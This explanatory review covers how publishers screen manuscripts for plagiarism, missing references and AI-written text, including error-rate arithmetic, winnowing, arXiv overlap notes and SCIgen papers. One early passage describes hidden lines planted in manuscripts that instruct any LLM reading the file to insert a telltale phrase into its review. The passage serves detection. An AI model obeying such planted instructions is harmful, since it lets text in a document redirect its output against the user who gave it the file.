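# Automated Checks for AI-Generated Text and References in Scientific Publishing: Do They Help or Harm the Research Record?

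## What the checks look for and how their errors are counted

Automated integrity checks are programs that search scientific manuscripts and peer reviews for signs that someone has broken a publishing rule. The older ones look for copied passages. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, publishers have added programs that look for references to works that do not exist and for text generated by a large language model (LLM), a kind of AI system that writes prose from a prompt. Journals, academic conferences and preprint servers (websites where researchers post papers before peer review) all run such checks. All three contribute to the research record, which is the published papers, preprints, references and corrections that later researchers rely on. Editors and researchers disagree about whether the checks make that record better or worse, and much of their disagreement is about how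 many mistakes the software makes and who is harmed by them.

### From submission to retraction

At a journal, an editor or an assistant first checks a new manuscript for scope, completeness and scientific quality. Editors turn many papers away at this stage, without sending them out for review, because they look weak, fall outside the journal's subject or break a rule. This is called desk rejection. The rest go to peer reviewers, usually two or three unpaid specialists, and the editor reads their reports before accepting the paper, rejecting it or asking for changes. Large computer science conferences follow the same steps against a fixed deadline, with program chairs in place of the editor. Under the program chairs are area chairs, senior volunteers who each oversee the reviews of a group of papers. A preprint server such as arXiv skips peer review, and moderators look at a paper only briefly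 before it goes online.

Editors can still act after publication. In *B. Scientific Misconduct*, part of its recommendations to journals, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) tells an editor who receives an allegation to start an inquiry and consider informing the authors' institution. During the inquiry, the editor may publish an expression of concern to warn readers. If an investigation proves misconduct, the editor retracts the article, which stays online, clearly labeled, with a notice explaining the retraction. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body for journals and publishers, rewrote its retraction guidance in August 2025. The guidance now lists undisclosed AI involvement as a ground for retraction, along with fraud and fictitious authorship, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties,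 and more*.

*Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), a study by the publishers' trade association STM, describes four points at which software is used in this process. At submission, programs examine email addresses, author identifiers, references, text and images. During peer review, they look for patterns that suggest manipulated reviews. After an editor decides to accept a paper, but before its authors are told, a further check covers the quality of the reviews and the changes made in revision. After publication, staff follow up concerns from readers and volunteer investigators. The consultants STM commissioned for the study spoke to 18 experts at 13 organisations, nearly all on the publishers' side, so the study is a better guide to what publishers do than to how well the checks work.

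One publisher told the consultants that its new tool had screened more than two million submissions in eight or nine months. Elsevier announced in *Elsevier expands article submission screening tool to strengthen research credibility* (2026) that its own program now covers nearly 2,000 journals. Smaller publishers can use the STM Integrity Hub, a shared platform with 20 separate tools. According to STM's June figures (2026), publishers screen 200,000 papers a month through the hub and intercept about 1,000 that they suspect came from a paper mill, a business that produces and sells fraudulent papers or authorship.

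### Four kinds of evidence

Text-matching software, such as iThenticate or Turnitin, finds passages that a manuscript shares with earlier documents and reports how much of the manuscript they make up, as a percentage called the similarity score. An editor can open each earlier document and compare it with the manuscript.

A reference checker looks up each cited work in bibliographic databases and lists those it cannot find. A failed search may mean that the work does not exist, that the citing authors mistyped its title, or that the databases do not include it.

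An AI-text detector is a statistical classifier that uses patterns in wording to estimate whether an LLM wrote a passage. It gives a probability or a label, but no second document to compare with the passage.

A planted instruction is a hidden line in a manuscript that tells any LLM reading the file to use a particular phrase. No reviewer would otherwise have reason to write the phrase, so if it appears in a review, the reviewer very probably gave the paper to an LLM.

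These differences affect how an accused author can respond. An author suspected of inventing a reference can produce the cited work, and one suspected of copying can point to a quotation mark or an earlier draft of the same paper. An author can't answer a detector's score in this way. The University of Kentucky's teaching centre, CELT, calls the score "the end result of sophisticated guesswork, not fact", in advice for instructors that applies equally to editors. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026) argue in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* that a report that "the detector returned 0.87" makes no claim, so the author has nothing to rebut and the conference chair has nothing to explain. A more accurate detector that reported the same number would not change this.

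Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia also point out that detectors do not measure what most rules forbid. Suppose one reviewer writes a full assessment and has an LLM correct the English, which most conferences allow. Another reviewer pastes a confidential manuscript into a public chatbot, which breaks the rules, but then writes every word of the review alone. A detector will rate the first review as more suspicious. Whether a flag is a mistake therefore depends on the rule as well as on who wrote the text.

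### Error rates and what a flag is worth

A flag is the software's signal that an item may break a rule, before anyone has judged it. Four quantities describe how far to believe it. The false positive rate, *f*, is the share of innocent items that the check flags. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of real violations that it flags. The base rate, *p*, is the share of all screened items that really break the rule. An editor with a flagged paper on the desk needs the fourth, the predictive value, which is the share of flagged items that really break the rule:

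predictive value = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

A check's positive predictive value is the number of violations it catches divided by the number of all items it flags, including innocent ones. If a check with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% screens 10,000 submissions, it will flag, on average, 90% of those with violations and 1% of those without.

| | 10% break the rule | 1% break the rule |
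|---|---|---|
| Violations | 1,000 | 100 |
| Violations flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Violations missed | 100 | 10 |
| Innocent submissions | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Innocent submissions flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Predictive value | 91% | 48% |

The software is the same in both columns, but ten in eleven of its flags are right in the first and slightly fewer than half in the second. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains the same effect in medical screening, where sensitivity stays roughly stable but predictive value falls as a disease gets rarer. A journal therefore can't work out how many flags will be right from a vendor's claim of "99% accuracy on human text" alone. It also needs to know what share of AI-generated text the software catches and how common such text is among its submissions.

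When violations are rare, predictive value depends more on the false positive rate than on sensitivity. In the right-hand column, raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% lifts the predictive value only to about 50%, while halving the false positive rate lifts it to about 65%. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia show the effect of a higher false positive rate, using an example with 20,000 submissions, a violation rate of 1% and a detector that catches 80% of violators. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector flags 160 violators and 198 authors who complied. At 5%, it flags the same 160 violators and 990 authors who complied, so about six of every seven accused authors are innocent.

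To measure an AI-text detector's false positive rate, researchers need texts known to be written without AI, so they mostly use writing from before ChatGPT. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) uses abstracts from 2013 to 2015, in subjects from chemistry to theology. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, it reports only how many the detectors flagged, because nobody can tell which of them were written with an LLM's help. Using older texts is a sound method, but it gives the rate for prose from a decade ago, and scientific English may have changed since.

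The false positive rate also depends on which results count as a flag. The commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram sort texts into "AI", "human" and "mixed". In tests on old university application essays, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false positives when only the "AI" label counted. When "mixed" labels and low-confidence results also counted, GPTZero's false positive rate for single essays rose about tenfold. A journal that acts on "mixed" or low-confidence results but quotes the rate for "AI" labels alone therefore understates its error rate.

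Error rates also depend on whether they are counted per paper or per item checked. Suppose a reference checker wrongly fails to find 1% of real works, and each paper cites 40. If the errors are independent, a third of honest papers will have at least one false alarm. For detectors that read a paper in separate stretches, or windows, the error rate per paper can instead be lower than the rate per window. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found that about 3% of reviews written by people and polished by an LLM were classified as fully AI-generated. Most of those reviews fit in one window. At that rate, a ten-window paper would have a one-in-seven-million chance of having more than half its windows wrongly flagged, again if errors were independent. They probably are not, since one author's habits of phrasing run through a whole paper,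 so the true figure is likely higher and can't be calculated from the 3%.

The base rate is usually the least certain of the three inputs, and counting flags does not reveal it. The Integrity Hub intercepted 1,000 of 200,000 papers, or 0.5%, so its rate of wrongful interception is at most roughly 0.5%. All 1,000 interceptions could still be wrong, and only a person who examines the flagged papers can find out. Examination usually settles cases of copied text and missing references. For AI-written prose, it often leaves only the author's word to weigh against the software's score. In every case, examining flagged papers does not reveal the violations that the software missed.

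### The argument over checking

The most obvious reason to use software is the volume of papers. STM counts 5.7 million articles, reviews and conference papers in 2024, up from 3.9 million five years earlier. Bauchner and Rivara (2026), in *Using AI to improve peer review and research integrity in scientific journals*, put biomedical output alone at more than 3 million papers a year and conclude that human editors and reviewers can no longer ensure integrity by themselves. A volunteer who spends an evening reviewing a manuscript will seldom look up forty references, and non-existent references have multiplied in published biomedical papers. This is a strong argument for programs that do tedious checks a person could repeat, but a weaker one for AI-text detectors, whose results no reviewer could confirm even with unlimited time.

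Supporters also point to weak disclosure. Most journals rely on authors to declare their use of AI, and ICMJE warns editors in *C. Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* that authors may not admit it even when asked. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use*, an orthopaedic review of journal rules, cites an earlier study that reported AI use in 90% of papers and disclosure in 1%. According to the review, deliberate concealment probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Unclear and inconsistent policies are partly responsible, and over-sensitive detectors may have inflated the 90%. That possible inflation makes the figure weak evidence for more detection.

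Opponents' first concern is people who are wrongly accused. *AI-assisted peer review*, a narrative review, argues that tools that save editors and reviewers time can burden authors with false positives and unexplained feedback. This burden may fall unevenly, since some detectors have flagged non-native writers of English more often. Avi Staiman, whose company edits papers for such writers, had already objected to the tools' opacity in 2023 in "Publishers, Don't Use AI Detection Tools!", published on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. He wrote that anyone can verify the matches plagiarism software looks for, whereas AI-written prose has no source to trace.

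The other worry is that people will trust the checks too much. The Kentucky centre describes automation bias, the tendency to treat a machine's output as more authoritative than it is, and notes that it affects even people who know the tool's limits. A clean result can also mislead. Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor of *The Lancet*, told Lin Zichen (2026), in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*, that automated screening at submission finds references missing from databases, but that current tools cannot reliably recognise the most realistic AI-generated ones. Her editors therefore check doubtful references further.

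Much of this disagreement depends on what happens after a paper is flagged. In *From Detection to Disclosure*, Zhou and Soulière (2025) advise editors to "query but don't accuse" and to treat detector results as hints that call for a closer look. Both hold roles at COPE but were writing in a personal capacity. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia would accept a loosely calibrated screen if it only decides which papers a person reads first. Where a flag can lead to desk rejection, they want the journal or conference to set the false positive rate it will tolerate before it sees any cases. A 48% predictive value is adequate for deciding what to read first, but indefensible when a flag can lead to desk rejection.

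### Five measures of help and harm

A check's benefit should be measured first by how many invented references, copied results and fabricated papers it keeps out of the research record. The number of flags or rejections is a poor substitute, because a paper that one journal rejects can appear unchanged in another.

But checks can harm the research record by wrongly excluding sound work. False positives cause some of these exclusions. Correct flags can cause them too, when a conference rejects a solid paper because its authors used an LLM to write the prose.

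The checks can increase or reduce editors' workload. In the right-hand column of the table, an editor who spends half an hour on each flag needs about 95 hours, more than half of them spent checking authors who did nothing wrong. The publishers in STM's study described the same tension between catching problems and creating an unsustainable number of false alarms.

Due process means that anyone accused should be told of the suspicion, see the evidence, have a human make the decision and be able to appeal. Versions of these ideas predate LLMs. The *RePAIR consensus guidelines* of 2018 tell publishers to begin with professional, open communication with the authors, and to notify an institution only after considering their reply. COPE now recommends that when a journal retracts papers in bulk, authors who had no part in the fraud should be offered a fresh review before the retraction notices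 appear.

Trust is the hardest of the five to measure, and there are at least two kinds. Readers need to believe what journals print, and authors need to believe that journals will treat them fairly. Editors have lost some trust too. Anna Wexler, a journal editor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Marketplace in *AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself* (2026) that it was "a little bit depressing and disheartening" to see colleagues submit articles written with AI. A check that catches such articles might restore her confidence in submissions, but a false accusation reduces an honest author's confidence in the journal.

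## Plagiarism software in journals and on arXiv

Journals have used text-matching software since 2008, much longer than they have used reference checkers or AI-text detectors. The record of text-matching is therefore the best evidence of how years of screening affect submissions, authors and published papers.

### From COPS to Similarity Check

In the mid-1990s, some publishers kept valuable documents off the internet because readers could copy them so easily. In *Copy Detection Mechanisms for Digital Documents* (1995), Brin, Davis and Garcia-Molina of Stanford proposed a server that would detect copies and described a working prototype called COPS. It splits each registered document into sentences and turns each sentence into a number with a hash function, a calculation that always gives the same number for the same text and almost always gives different numbers for different texts. To check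 a new document, COPS hashes its sentences, looks up the resulting numbers and reports any registered document that shares more than a set proportion of those sentences. A person then compares the two documents.

Brin and colleagues tried COPS on 92 technical documents, about half of them in small groups of related papers, such as the conference and journal versions of the same work. Related documents had 53% of their sentences in common on average, and unrelated ones 0.6%, or two or three sentences. Some of the matches between unrelated documents were stock phrases about funding. Others came from abbreviations such as "U.S.", where COPS took the full stops for the ends of sentences, so two papers that mentioned the country could match on the "sentence" *S*. Ignoring common sentences, short sentences, short words and numbers cut the figure for unrelated documents to 0.03%. They still thought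 that most of the violations they cared about "require a decision by a human being", and gave plagiarism as their main example.

Universities adopted text matching before publishers did. iParadigms sold them Turnitin, which compares student essays with web pages, publications and earlier essays, and offered a corporate version, iThenticate. *Text-Based Plagiarism in Scientific Publishing* (Li, 2012) describes how iParadigms then worked with Crossref, a non-profit association of publishers, to launch CrossCheck, now called Similarity Check, which runs on iThenticate. Publishers who join pay less for each check. In return, they must supply their own published articles to Turnitin's database (Crossref, *Similarity Check*), so the database grows with every new member.

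An early supporter, Baždarić (2012), in *Plagiarism detection*, welcomed the change because finding copied text no longer depended on chance or an alert reviewer. Membership grew from 1,531 publishers in 2020 to 1,964 in 2021, according to Crossref's *Similarity Check news iThenticate v2.0 ready for launch*. Editors checked 2.4 million manuscripts in the first seven months of 2021, 26% more than in the same months of 2020. The publisher MDPI checks every submission, according to *A Critical Assessment of the Peer Review Process in Life*, while the medical journal *Genetics in Medicine* for some years checked only papers it was about to accept.

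### How winnowing finds a copied passage

COPS has an obvious weakness. Changing one word in a sentence changes its hash, so a copyist who alters a word in every sentence escapes. Matching short runs of characters instead of sentences makes this harder, but a document contains almost as many runs as characters, and storing all of them takes too much space. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, in *Winnowing* (2003), solved the problem by storing only a few of the hashes, chosen so that no long match can slip through. The procedure has four steps:

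1. Remove spaces, punctuation and capital letters.
2. Hash every run of *k* characters.
3. Slide a window along the list of hashes, *w* at a time, and keep the smallest hash in each window (the rightmost one if there is a tie).
4. Store the kept hashes, which serve as the document's fingerprints, and look for the same numbers in other documents.

Their own example is the line "A do run run run, a do run run", with *k* = 5 and *w* = 4. Without spaces and punctuation it becomes *adorunrunrunadorunrun*. The letters *adorunrun* occur at the beginning and again at the end, so the line contains a copy of part of itself. These are the runs of five letters in that passage, with made-up hashes:

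| Run | adoru | dorun | orunr | runru | unrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | 77 | 74 | 42 | 17 | 98 |

The program keeps the smallest hash in each window. The first window holds 77, 74, 42 and 17, so the program keeps 17. The next holds 74, 42, 17 and 98, and the smallest is the same 17, so the program stores nothing new. The same hashes recur at the end of the line, where the program stores 17 again, and it detects the copy by matching the two stored 17s.

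The program would have found even a slightly shorter copy. The eight letters *adorunru* contain exactly four runs of five, which fill one window. That window always holds the hashes 77, 74, 42 and 17, whatever the surrounding text, and the program keeps the smallest, 17. In general, a passage of *n* characters contains *n* − *k* + 1 runs, so a passage of *w* + *k* − 1 characters contains *w* runs and fills a window. Two documents that share a passage of at least this length must therefore share at least one fingerprint. A shared passage of seven letters would fill only three of the four places in a window, and the program could keep a smaller hash from the neighbouring text instead. Passages shorter than *k* never match, by design, because everyone uses common words.

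Simpler ways of selecting hashes can miss copied text. If a program keeps every tenth hash, a single extra letter at the start of a copy shifts the selection and hides the copy. If it keeps only the hashes divisible by a fixed number, an extra letter does no harm, but long stretches of text may contain no such hash. Schleimer and colleagues found a stretch of more than 29,900 characters without one in a collection of 500,000 web pages.

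Winnowing also needs little storage. When the window moves one step, its old and new positions together cover *w* + 1 hashes. The program stores a new hash only if the smallest of these is the one that just left the window or the one that just entered it. With random hashes, the chance of that is 2/(*w* + 1). For a window of 100 this is just under 2%, and the program stored about 2% of the hashes on the web pages.

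The inventors also report that false positives "appear to be non-existent" in MOSS, their service for finding copied programming homework. This means that when MOSS reports shared text, the text really is shared. A match does not show whether anyone did something wrong, and most of the trouble journals have had with text matching has come from trying to decide that.

### What the scans found

Harold Garner's group at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center ran the first large scan of the medical literature. Their program, eTBLAST, compared each abstract in MEDLINE, the main index of biomedical articles, with the most closely related abstract. The group put the most similar pairs, more than 70,000 articles, into a public database called Déjà vu, and curators then examined pairs by hand. Scientific American's *Scan Uncovers Thousands of Copycat Scientific Articles* reported the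 group's estimate that up to 200,000 of some 17 million MEDLINE papers could be duplicates. "We're pointing out possible plagiarism. You be the judge," Garner told Science News for *Study finds plenty of apparent plagiarism*.

The group's later comparison of full texts justified his caution. Sun, Errami and colleagues (2010), in *Systematic Characterizations of Text Similarity in Full Text Biomedical Publications*, found 748 pairs with very similar abstracts, but only 150 of those pairs also had very similar full texts. Another 282 pairs had similar full texts but dissimilar abstracts. As a test for copied papers, a matching abstract therefore had a predictive value of 20% and a sensitivity of 35%, so reading the papers was essential. (The paper labels the 20% "specificity" and gives a sensitivity above 99.9%, which its counts do not support.)

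Tara Long and others in the group did that reading for a survey in *Science*, which The Scholarly Kitchen (2009) summarised. Déjà vu then held about 9,100 entries with high similarity and no shared author. From these the researchers had identified 212 pairs of articles with signs of plagiarism, which shared an average of 86% of their text. They sent questionnaires about 163 pairs to the authors and editors on both sides and received replies about 144. Of the original authors, 93% had not known about the copy. Among 60 replies from the later authors, 35% admitted borrowing and mostly apologised, while 28% denied wrongdoing. Another 22% came from co-authors who said they had taken no part in the writing, and 17% from people who said they had not known their names were on the paper.

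The questionnaires prompted journals to open 83 investigations, and editors said that 46 of these led to retraction. This is the most direct evidence that text matching has corrected the published record. But journals made these corrections because outsiders wrote to their editors, and almost half of the duplicates led to no action. Some editors used "retraction" to mean only a published comment or the removal of the article from a website. MEDLINE showed a retraction only if the journal asked it to, so readers could still find the copy without a warning. However, few readers seem to have relied on the duplicates. Other articles had cited them twice on average, compared with 28 times for the originals.

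Journals that began to screen submissions found much more copying than the scans of published papers had. Zhang (2010), in the *Nature* letter *Chinese journal finds 31% of submissions plagiarized*, reported that CrossCheck had found "unoriginal material" in 692 of 2,233 papers sent to the *Journal of Zhejiang University–Science* since October 2008. The headline calls all of these papers plagiarized, a stronger claim than the letter makes. Yuehong Zhang, the journal's director, had already broken down the first eight months of results in a longer article, *CrossCheck* (Zhang, 2010). Of 662 papers, 151 had unreasonable copying, including authors' reuse of their own work, but only 39 (6%) raised serious suspicions of plagiarism. If the same proportion of the papers flagged later were serious cases, the 31% in the headline would fall to about 8%.

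People remembered the larger number. Critics accused Zhang of shaming Chinese scientists, according to NPR's *Plagiarism Plague Hinders China's Scientific Ambition*, although she had stressed that many of the papers came from abroad.

### arXiv's public notes

arXiv has an unusual way of dealing with copied text: it posts the paper and tells readers about the overlap. The idea grew out of a scan of nearly 300,000 manuscripts by Daria Sorokina, then a graduate student at Cornell. About 10% had blocks of text in common with other manuscripts, Physics Today (2007) reported. Less than 1% remained suspect once she had set aside authors' reuse of their own text and other innocent overlaps. Of 20 pairs with among the highest levels of overlap, 16 turned out to be plagiarism.

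A later, larger study by Citron and Ginsparg (2014), *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus*, compared all of the roughly 757,000 articles on arXiv with one another. (Paul Ginsparg founded arXiv.) They used winnowing on words instead of characters. The program hashes every run of seven words and keeps the smallest of every six consecutive hashes, which guarantees that it finds any shared passage of at least twelve words. It ignores runs that at least four unconnected groups of authors have used, since these are probably stock phrases.

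Authors mostly reused their own text. They did this about ten times as often as they copied from other people's papers with a citation, and about a hundred times as often as they copied without one. Much of the reuse was in theses, reviews and conference papers, where many fields accept it. Outside those categories, fewer than 0.6% of articles shared at least half their text with other papers. Copying from uncited work was rarer and came from a small group. Only 210 of 127,270 authors had copied a significant amount from uncited work, roughly seven sentences or more, in at least 24% of their papers. Ginsparg told Steele (2014) that the aim was "to characterize the accepted practice, not to be judgmental".

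Since June 2011, arXiv has added a note to the public record of any new paper whose text overlaps with earlier papers far more than usual. In 2014 about 250 papers a month received one, just over 3% of submissions. The threshold is higher for authors' own text than for other people's, and arXiv does not object when authors repeat their earlier work in a paper they have labelled as a review or thesis. Authors can avoid a note about their own earlier papers by declaring the overlap, and they can ask moderators to remove a note they think is mistaken.

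Citron and Ginsparg describe how authors reacted. Some did nothing about the note, even when they uploaded a new version. Others revised the paper repeatedly until the note disappeared, and a few of these asked for a list of the copied passages, which arXiv did not give them. A third group objected, either denying that any overlap could exist or insisting that everybody wrote this way.

For the research record, adding a note to a paper is clearly better than rejecting it, because the paper stays available and readers can judge for themselves whether the note is right. A correct note also tells them something that a rejection would have hidden. However, a mistaken note publicly embarrasses an innocent author until a moderator removes it. The system also misses a lot of copying, because arXiv compares papers only with others on its own server.

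### Similarity scores as verdicts

Plagiarism software reports a percentage, which makes it tempting for journals to let the software decide whether to accept a paper. Debora Weber-Wulff, a professor of media and computing in Berlin who has tested such programs for many years, criticized this practice in *Nature* in 2019. Her article, *Plagiarism detectors are a crutch, and a problem*, begins with the remark that many academics "seem to believe in magic numbers" about plagiarism. In a passage reprinted by Mind Matters (2019), she advises editors to read the text first, look for inconsistent references and put a few distinctive words into a search engine. Only if something still seems wrong should they use the software, preferably two or three programs, and read the reports rather than rely on the scores.

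A case from the same year illustrates her concern. Jean-François Bonnefon, a behavioural scientist at France's national research centre, said that a journal's program had rejected his manuscript for plagiarism. According to Mind Matters' *FAIL* (2019), which quotes a report in *The Scientist*, the program had flagged the methods, the references and the authors' affiliations. He thought a person would have seen the mistake in two minutes, but said there was "obviously no human in the loop here". Other academics replied that the same thing had happened to them.

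Weber-Wulff also took part in the largest comparative test of the period, by Tomáš Foltýnek and colleagues in the European Network for Academic Integrity. In 2018 and 2019 they tested 15 programs on material in eight languages. Some of the programs found part of the copied text but not all of it, and they sometimes marked text that nobody had copied. Weber-Wulff announced the results on her blog, Copy-Shake-Paste, in *Testing of Support Tools for Plagiarism Detection* (2020), where she complained that people mistakenly call these programs "plagiarism-detection tools". She added that the vendors had told the testers that everything had changed since.

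The best numbers on fixed thresholds come from *Genetics in Medicine*. Higgins, Lin and Evans (2016), in *Plagiarism in submitted manuscripts*, ran 399 consecutive submissions through iThenticate, and one of them then went through every report by hand. She counted a manuscript as plagiarised if it contained a single sentence with 80% of its words copied from an earlier paper. She did not count the methods section, standard definitions or sentences that nobody could reasonably phrase another way. By this strict standard, 66 manuscripts contained plagiarism and 333 did not. The sensitivity and specificity in the paper give the following counts for different cut-off scores:

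| Cut-off score | Plagiarised manuscripts flagged (of 66) | Other manuscripts flagged (of 333) | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63 | 172 | 27% |
| 15% | 56 | 65 | 46% |
| 20% | 46 | 31 | 60% |
| 25% | 31 | 11 | 74% |
| 40% | 7 | 0 | 100% |

Higgins and colleagues judged a similarity score of 15% the best compromise, though more than half of the flags at that score are wrong. Journals have nevertheless set firm limits, and these vary widely. Some treat 10% as unacceptable, according to *Upgrading instructions for authors of scholarly journals*. The *Beilstein Journal of Organic Chemistry* immediately rejects anything above about 20%, but it excludes references, methods and short phrases from the count, which should spare some innocent authors. Zhang's journal automatically rejected papers above 40–50%. On the figures from *Genetics in Medicine*, a 40% limit would reject no acceptable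 papers but would miss almost all the plagiarised ones, while a 10% limit would reject nearly three acceptable papers for each plagiarised one.

Even the sensitivity in the table is probably too high, because the person checking by hand looked only at passages that iThenticate had highlighted, so the figures exclude copying that the software missed altogether. Zhang describes such a case, a paper that shared only 18% of its main text with an earlier article but had identical references. When her staff looked further, they found that all the figures and tables were identical too. She put the real duplication at nearly 80%.

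Checking by hand is also quick, taking about six minutes for a manuscript with copied text and one minute for a manuscript without. At those speeds, an editor could read the reports on all 121 manuscripts above the 15% cut-off in under seven hours, spread over the year or so in which the journal received them. Since checking takes so little time, it is hard to defend deciding by the score alone.

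### Reused methods and borrowed English

Much of the text that inflates scores is in methods sections. Sun and colleagues found similar passages there 3.6 times as often as in introductions and nearly six times as often as in results. But among 193 pairs of papers that curators had confirmed as duplicates, the results sections matched most often, in 94% of pairs. A copied results section is therefore much stronger evidence of a duplicate paper than a copied methods section, but a single score combines the two.

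Editors disagree about whether copying text in methods sections is wrong. Li reports that an Elsevier director pointed out how few ways there are to describe a routine laboratory step such as running a gel. Zhang thinks authors should describe even standard procedures in their own words. Higgins and colleagues note that COPE and the US Office of Research Integrity accept some reuse in methods sections. Allowing some reuse seems better, since rewording a protocol that works adds no knowledge and may introduce an error. Excluding methods sections from the check may not improve the software's score much, though. When Higgins and colleagues removed the methods, title page and acknowledgements before running iThenticate, the score separated plagiarised from acceptable manuscripts only slightly better, and the difference could have been due to chance.

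Plagiarism checks mostly affect authors writing in a second language. In the *Genetics in Medicine* sample, a third of manuscripts from countries where English is not an official language contained copied sentences, compared with 5% of the others. In about half of all the manuscripts with copying, the text came from the authors' own earlier papers, and none reused data. On arXiv, too, the countries with the highest rates of text reuse were mostly ones where few people speak English.

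Some of these authors defend the practice. One physicist quoted by Li said that he and his colleagues were "just borrowing better English" for their introductions, and that their results, the part that mattered, were original. Others argued that native speakers had set the rules of publishing to their own advantage. A Chinese scientist disagreed, writing on his blog that anyone who reproduces other people's text in an introduction is choosing to be "a low-level scientist".

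COPE's advice, as Li describes it in 2012, is a compromise. If an author has presented large portions of someone else's text or data as their own, the editor should treat it as clear plagiarism. If the author has copied only short phrases, as in COPE's example of a non-native speaker's discussion section, the editor should write in neutral terms, ask for rewording or quotation marks, and continue the review. This protects the research as well as the author, because a paper with original data and a borrowed introduction is worth keeping. An editor who rejects such a paper because of its similarity score keeps a sound result out of the record when the author could have fixed the problem by rewriting for an afternoon.

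But journals that ask for a rewrite can still end up treating the similarity score as the test. *Need to have more Biomedical Journals with Impact Factor and importance of publication audits* reports that the *Pakistan Journal of Medical Sciences* tells authors whose papers are interesting to bring the score down to "acceptable limits". In 2018 the journal rejected only four of 1,719 submissions for plagiarism. Authors can also buy access to iThenticate and check their papers before submission. Some will find a missing quotation mark, but others will change words until the match disappears, and text matching can't detect thoroughly reworded copying.

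### Consent to storage

Text matching requires a large collection of other people's writing. Four American high-school students sued Turnitin's owner, iParadigms, for copyright infringement because their schools made them submit essays through Turnitin, which kept copies to compare with later essays. In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), a federal appeals court held that storing the essays was fair use, the exception in US law that allows some copying without the owner's permission. The court reasoned that Turnitin used the essays to find matching text, not for what the students had expressed in them, and that the stored copies did not compete with the originals in any market.

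The decision rested on fair use, so it did not resolve the students' complaint that nobody had given them a choice. Journals avoid part of this problem because the articles that Crossref's members supply are already public. But the publisher, not the author, agrees to the exchange, and an author who wants to publish in a member's journal has little say in it.

### Whether copying fell

Before arXiv had added any notes, Ginsparg raised the central question in Physics Today: "Will we train people to be more clever and to make more word changes ..."

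Journals' results since then have been discouraging. The editors of the Beilstein journal began screening all manuscripts in 2011 and turned away around 20% of submissions for similarity. In *The Beilstein Journal of Organic Chemistry and the changing face of scientific publishing*, they report no significant fall in the number of problem manuscripts. Zhang's figures rose from 23% of submissions in the first eight months to 31% over almost two years, despite her lectures and articles on the subject. The rise may not mean that authors were copying more, since a growing database finds more matches in the same text and she may have counted differently the second time. In November 2014, *Genetics in Medicine* published instructions on plagiarism in Chinese, but the share of manuscripts from China with copied text barely changed, from 23 of 53 to 13 of 31. With numbers that small, the journal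 could have missed a moderate effect.

Evidence from universities is mixed. According to the same *Physics Today* article, behaviour changed after Louis Bloomfield, a physicist at the University of Virginia, began checking his students' work, but the article gives no rates, and 45 students either left or were found guilty in the process. In *Software Is Not the Silver Bullet to Defeat Plagiarism* (Social Science Space, 2019), researchers describe their study of South Africa's public universities, which found that relying on Turnitin had made students' behaviour worse.

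These figures all describe submitted manuscripts. Even if authors copied as much as before, a journal could publish much less copied text, which would benefit its readers but might not benefit the literature as a whole. *Genetics in Medicine* rejected 57 of its 66 plagiarised manuscripts, mostly without review and for reasons other than the copying. Higgins and colleagues later found 37 of them in other journals, 34 with almost exactly the same text.

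To measure deterrence, someone would have to run the same program, with the same database, on papers from before and after screening began. arXiv, which began screening in June 2011, is well suited to this because it holds the full texts from both periods. Citron and Ginsparg proposed repeating their analysis after a few years for this reason, but were not sure what it would show. Authors might write differently, make cosmetic changes to escape the note, or see so many notes on other people's papers that they conclude copying is normal.

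## Screening for computer-written nonsense and disguised copying

Text-matching software misses papers that a program has put together from stock parts, and copied papers in which most of the words have been changed. Journals and conferences have published both kinds, and many of these papers make no sense. Researchers outside the publishing houses found them by searching for the odd wording left by the programs that generated or reworded them.

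### A grammar for fake papers

In 2005 Jeremy Stribling, Dan Aguayo and Max Krohn, three students at MIT, spent a week or two writing SCIgen, a program that generates random computer-science papers with graphs, figures and citations. The students' *SCIgen* page at MIT CSAIL gives their aim as "to maximize amusement, rather than coherence". They suspected that certain conferences that kept sending them spam would accept anything. A large conference in Florida accepted one SCIgen paper, known as "Rooter", as a "non-reviewed paper", according to MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals*. The organisers withdrew the students' invitation once the hoax was public.

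SCIgen uses a context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing placeholders with words or further placeholders. *Detection of computer generated papers in scientific literature*, by Labbé, Labbé and Portet, illustrates this with a toy grammar that imitates Churchill's wartime speech. The program writes "We shall VERB in the PLACE", stops there one time in four, and otherwise adds another clause. It picks each verb and each place from a list of six, so the complete sentence "We shall sing in the air" has a probability of 1/4 × 1/6 × 1/6, or 1 in 144. SCIgen does the same with frames such as "The ACTIVITY is an ADJECTIVE PROBLEM" and long lists of jargon. The sentences mostly sound right because a person wrote the frames, but nothing connects one sentence to the next.

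### Measuring the distance between texts

As a prank in 2010, Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, used SCIgen to generate 102 papers by an invented researcher, Ike Antkare, and got Google Scholar to index them. By its count, Antkare became the 21st most cited scientist in the world. Labbé then searched for SCIgen papers that other people had published.

The method he developed with Dominique Labbé, published in 2013, ignores meaning and word order and compares only how often each word occurs. For two texts *A* and *B* of *N* words each, the distance is

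δ(*A*, *B*) = Σ |*F*<sub>A</sub>(*w*) − *F*<sub>B</sub>(*w*)| / 2*N*

where *F*<sub>A</sub>(*w*) is the number of times the word *w* occurs in *A*, and the sum runs over every word in either text. If one text is longer, its counts have to be scaled down first. "We shall fight in the fields" and "We shall dance in the fields" differ by one "fight" and one "dance", so their distance is 2/12, or about 0.17. Texts with identical word counts have a distance of 0, and texts with no word in common a distance of 1.

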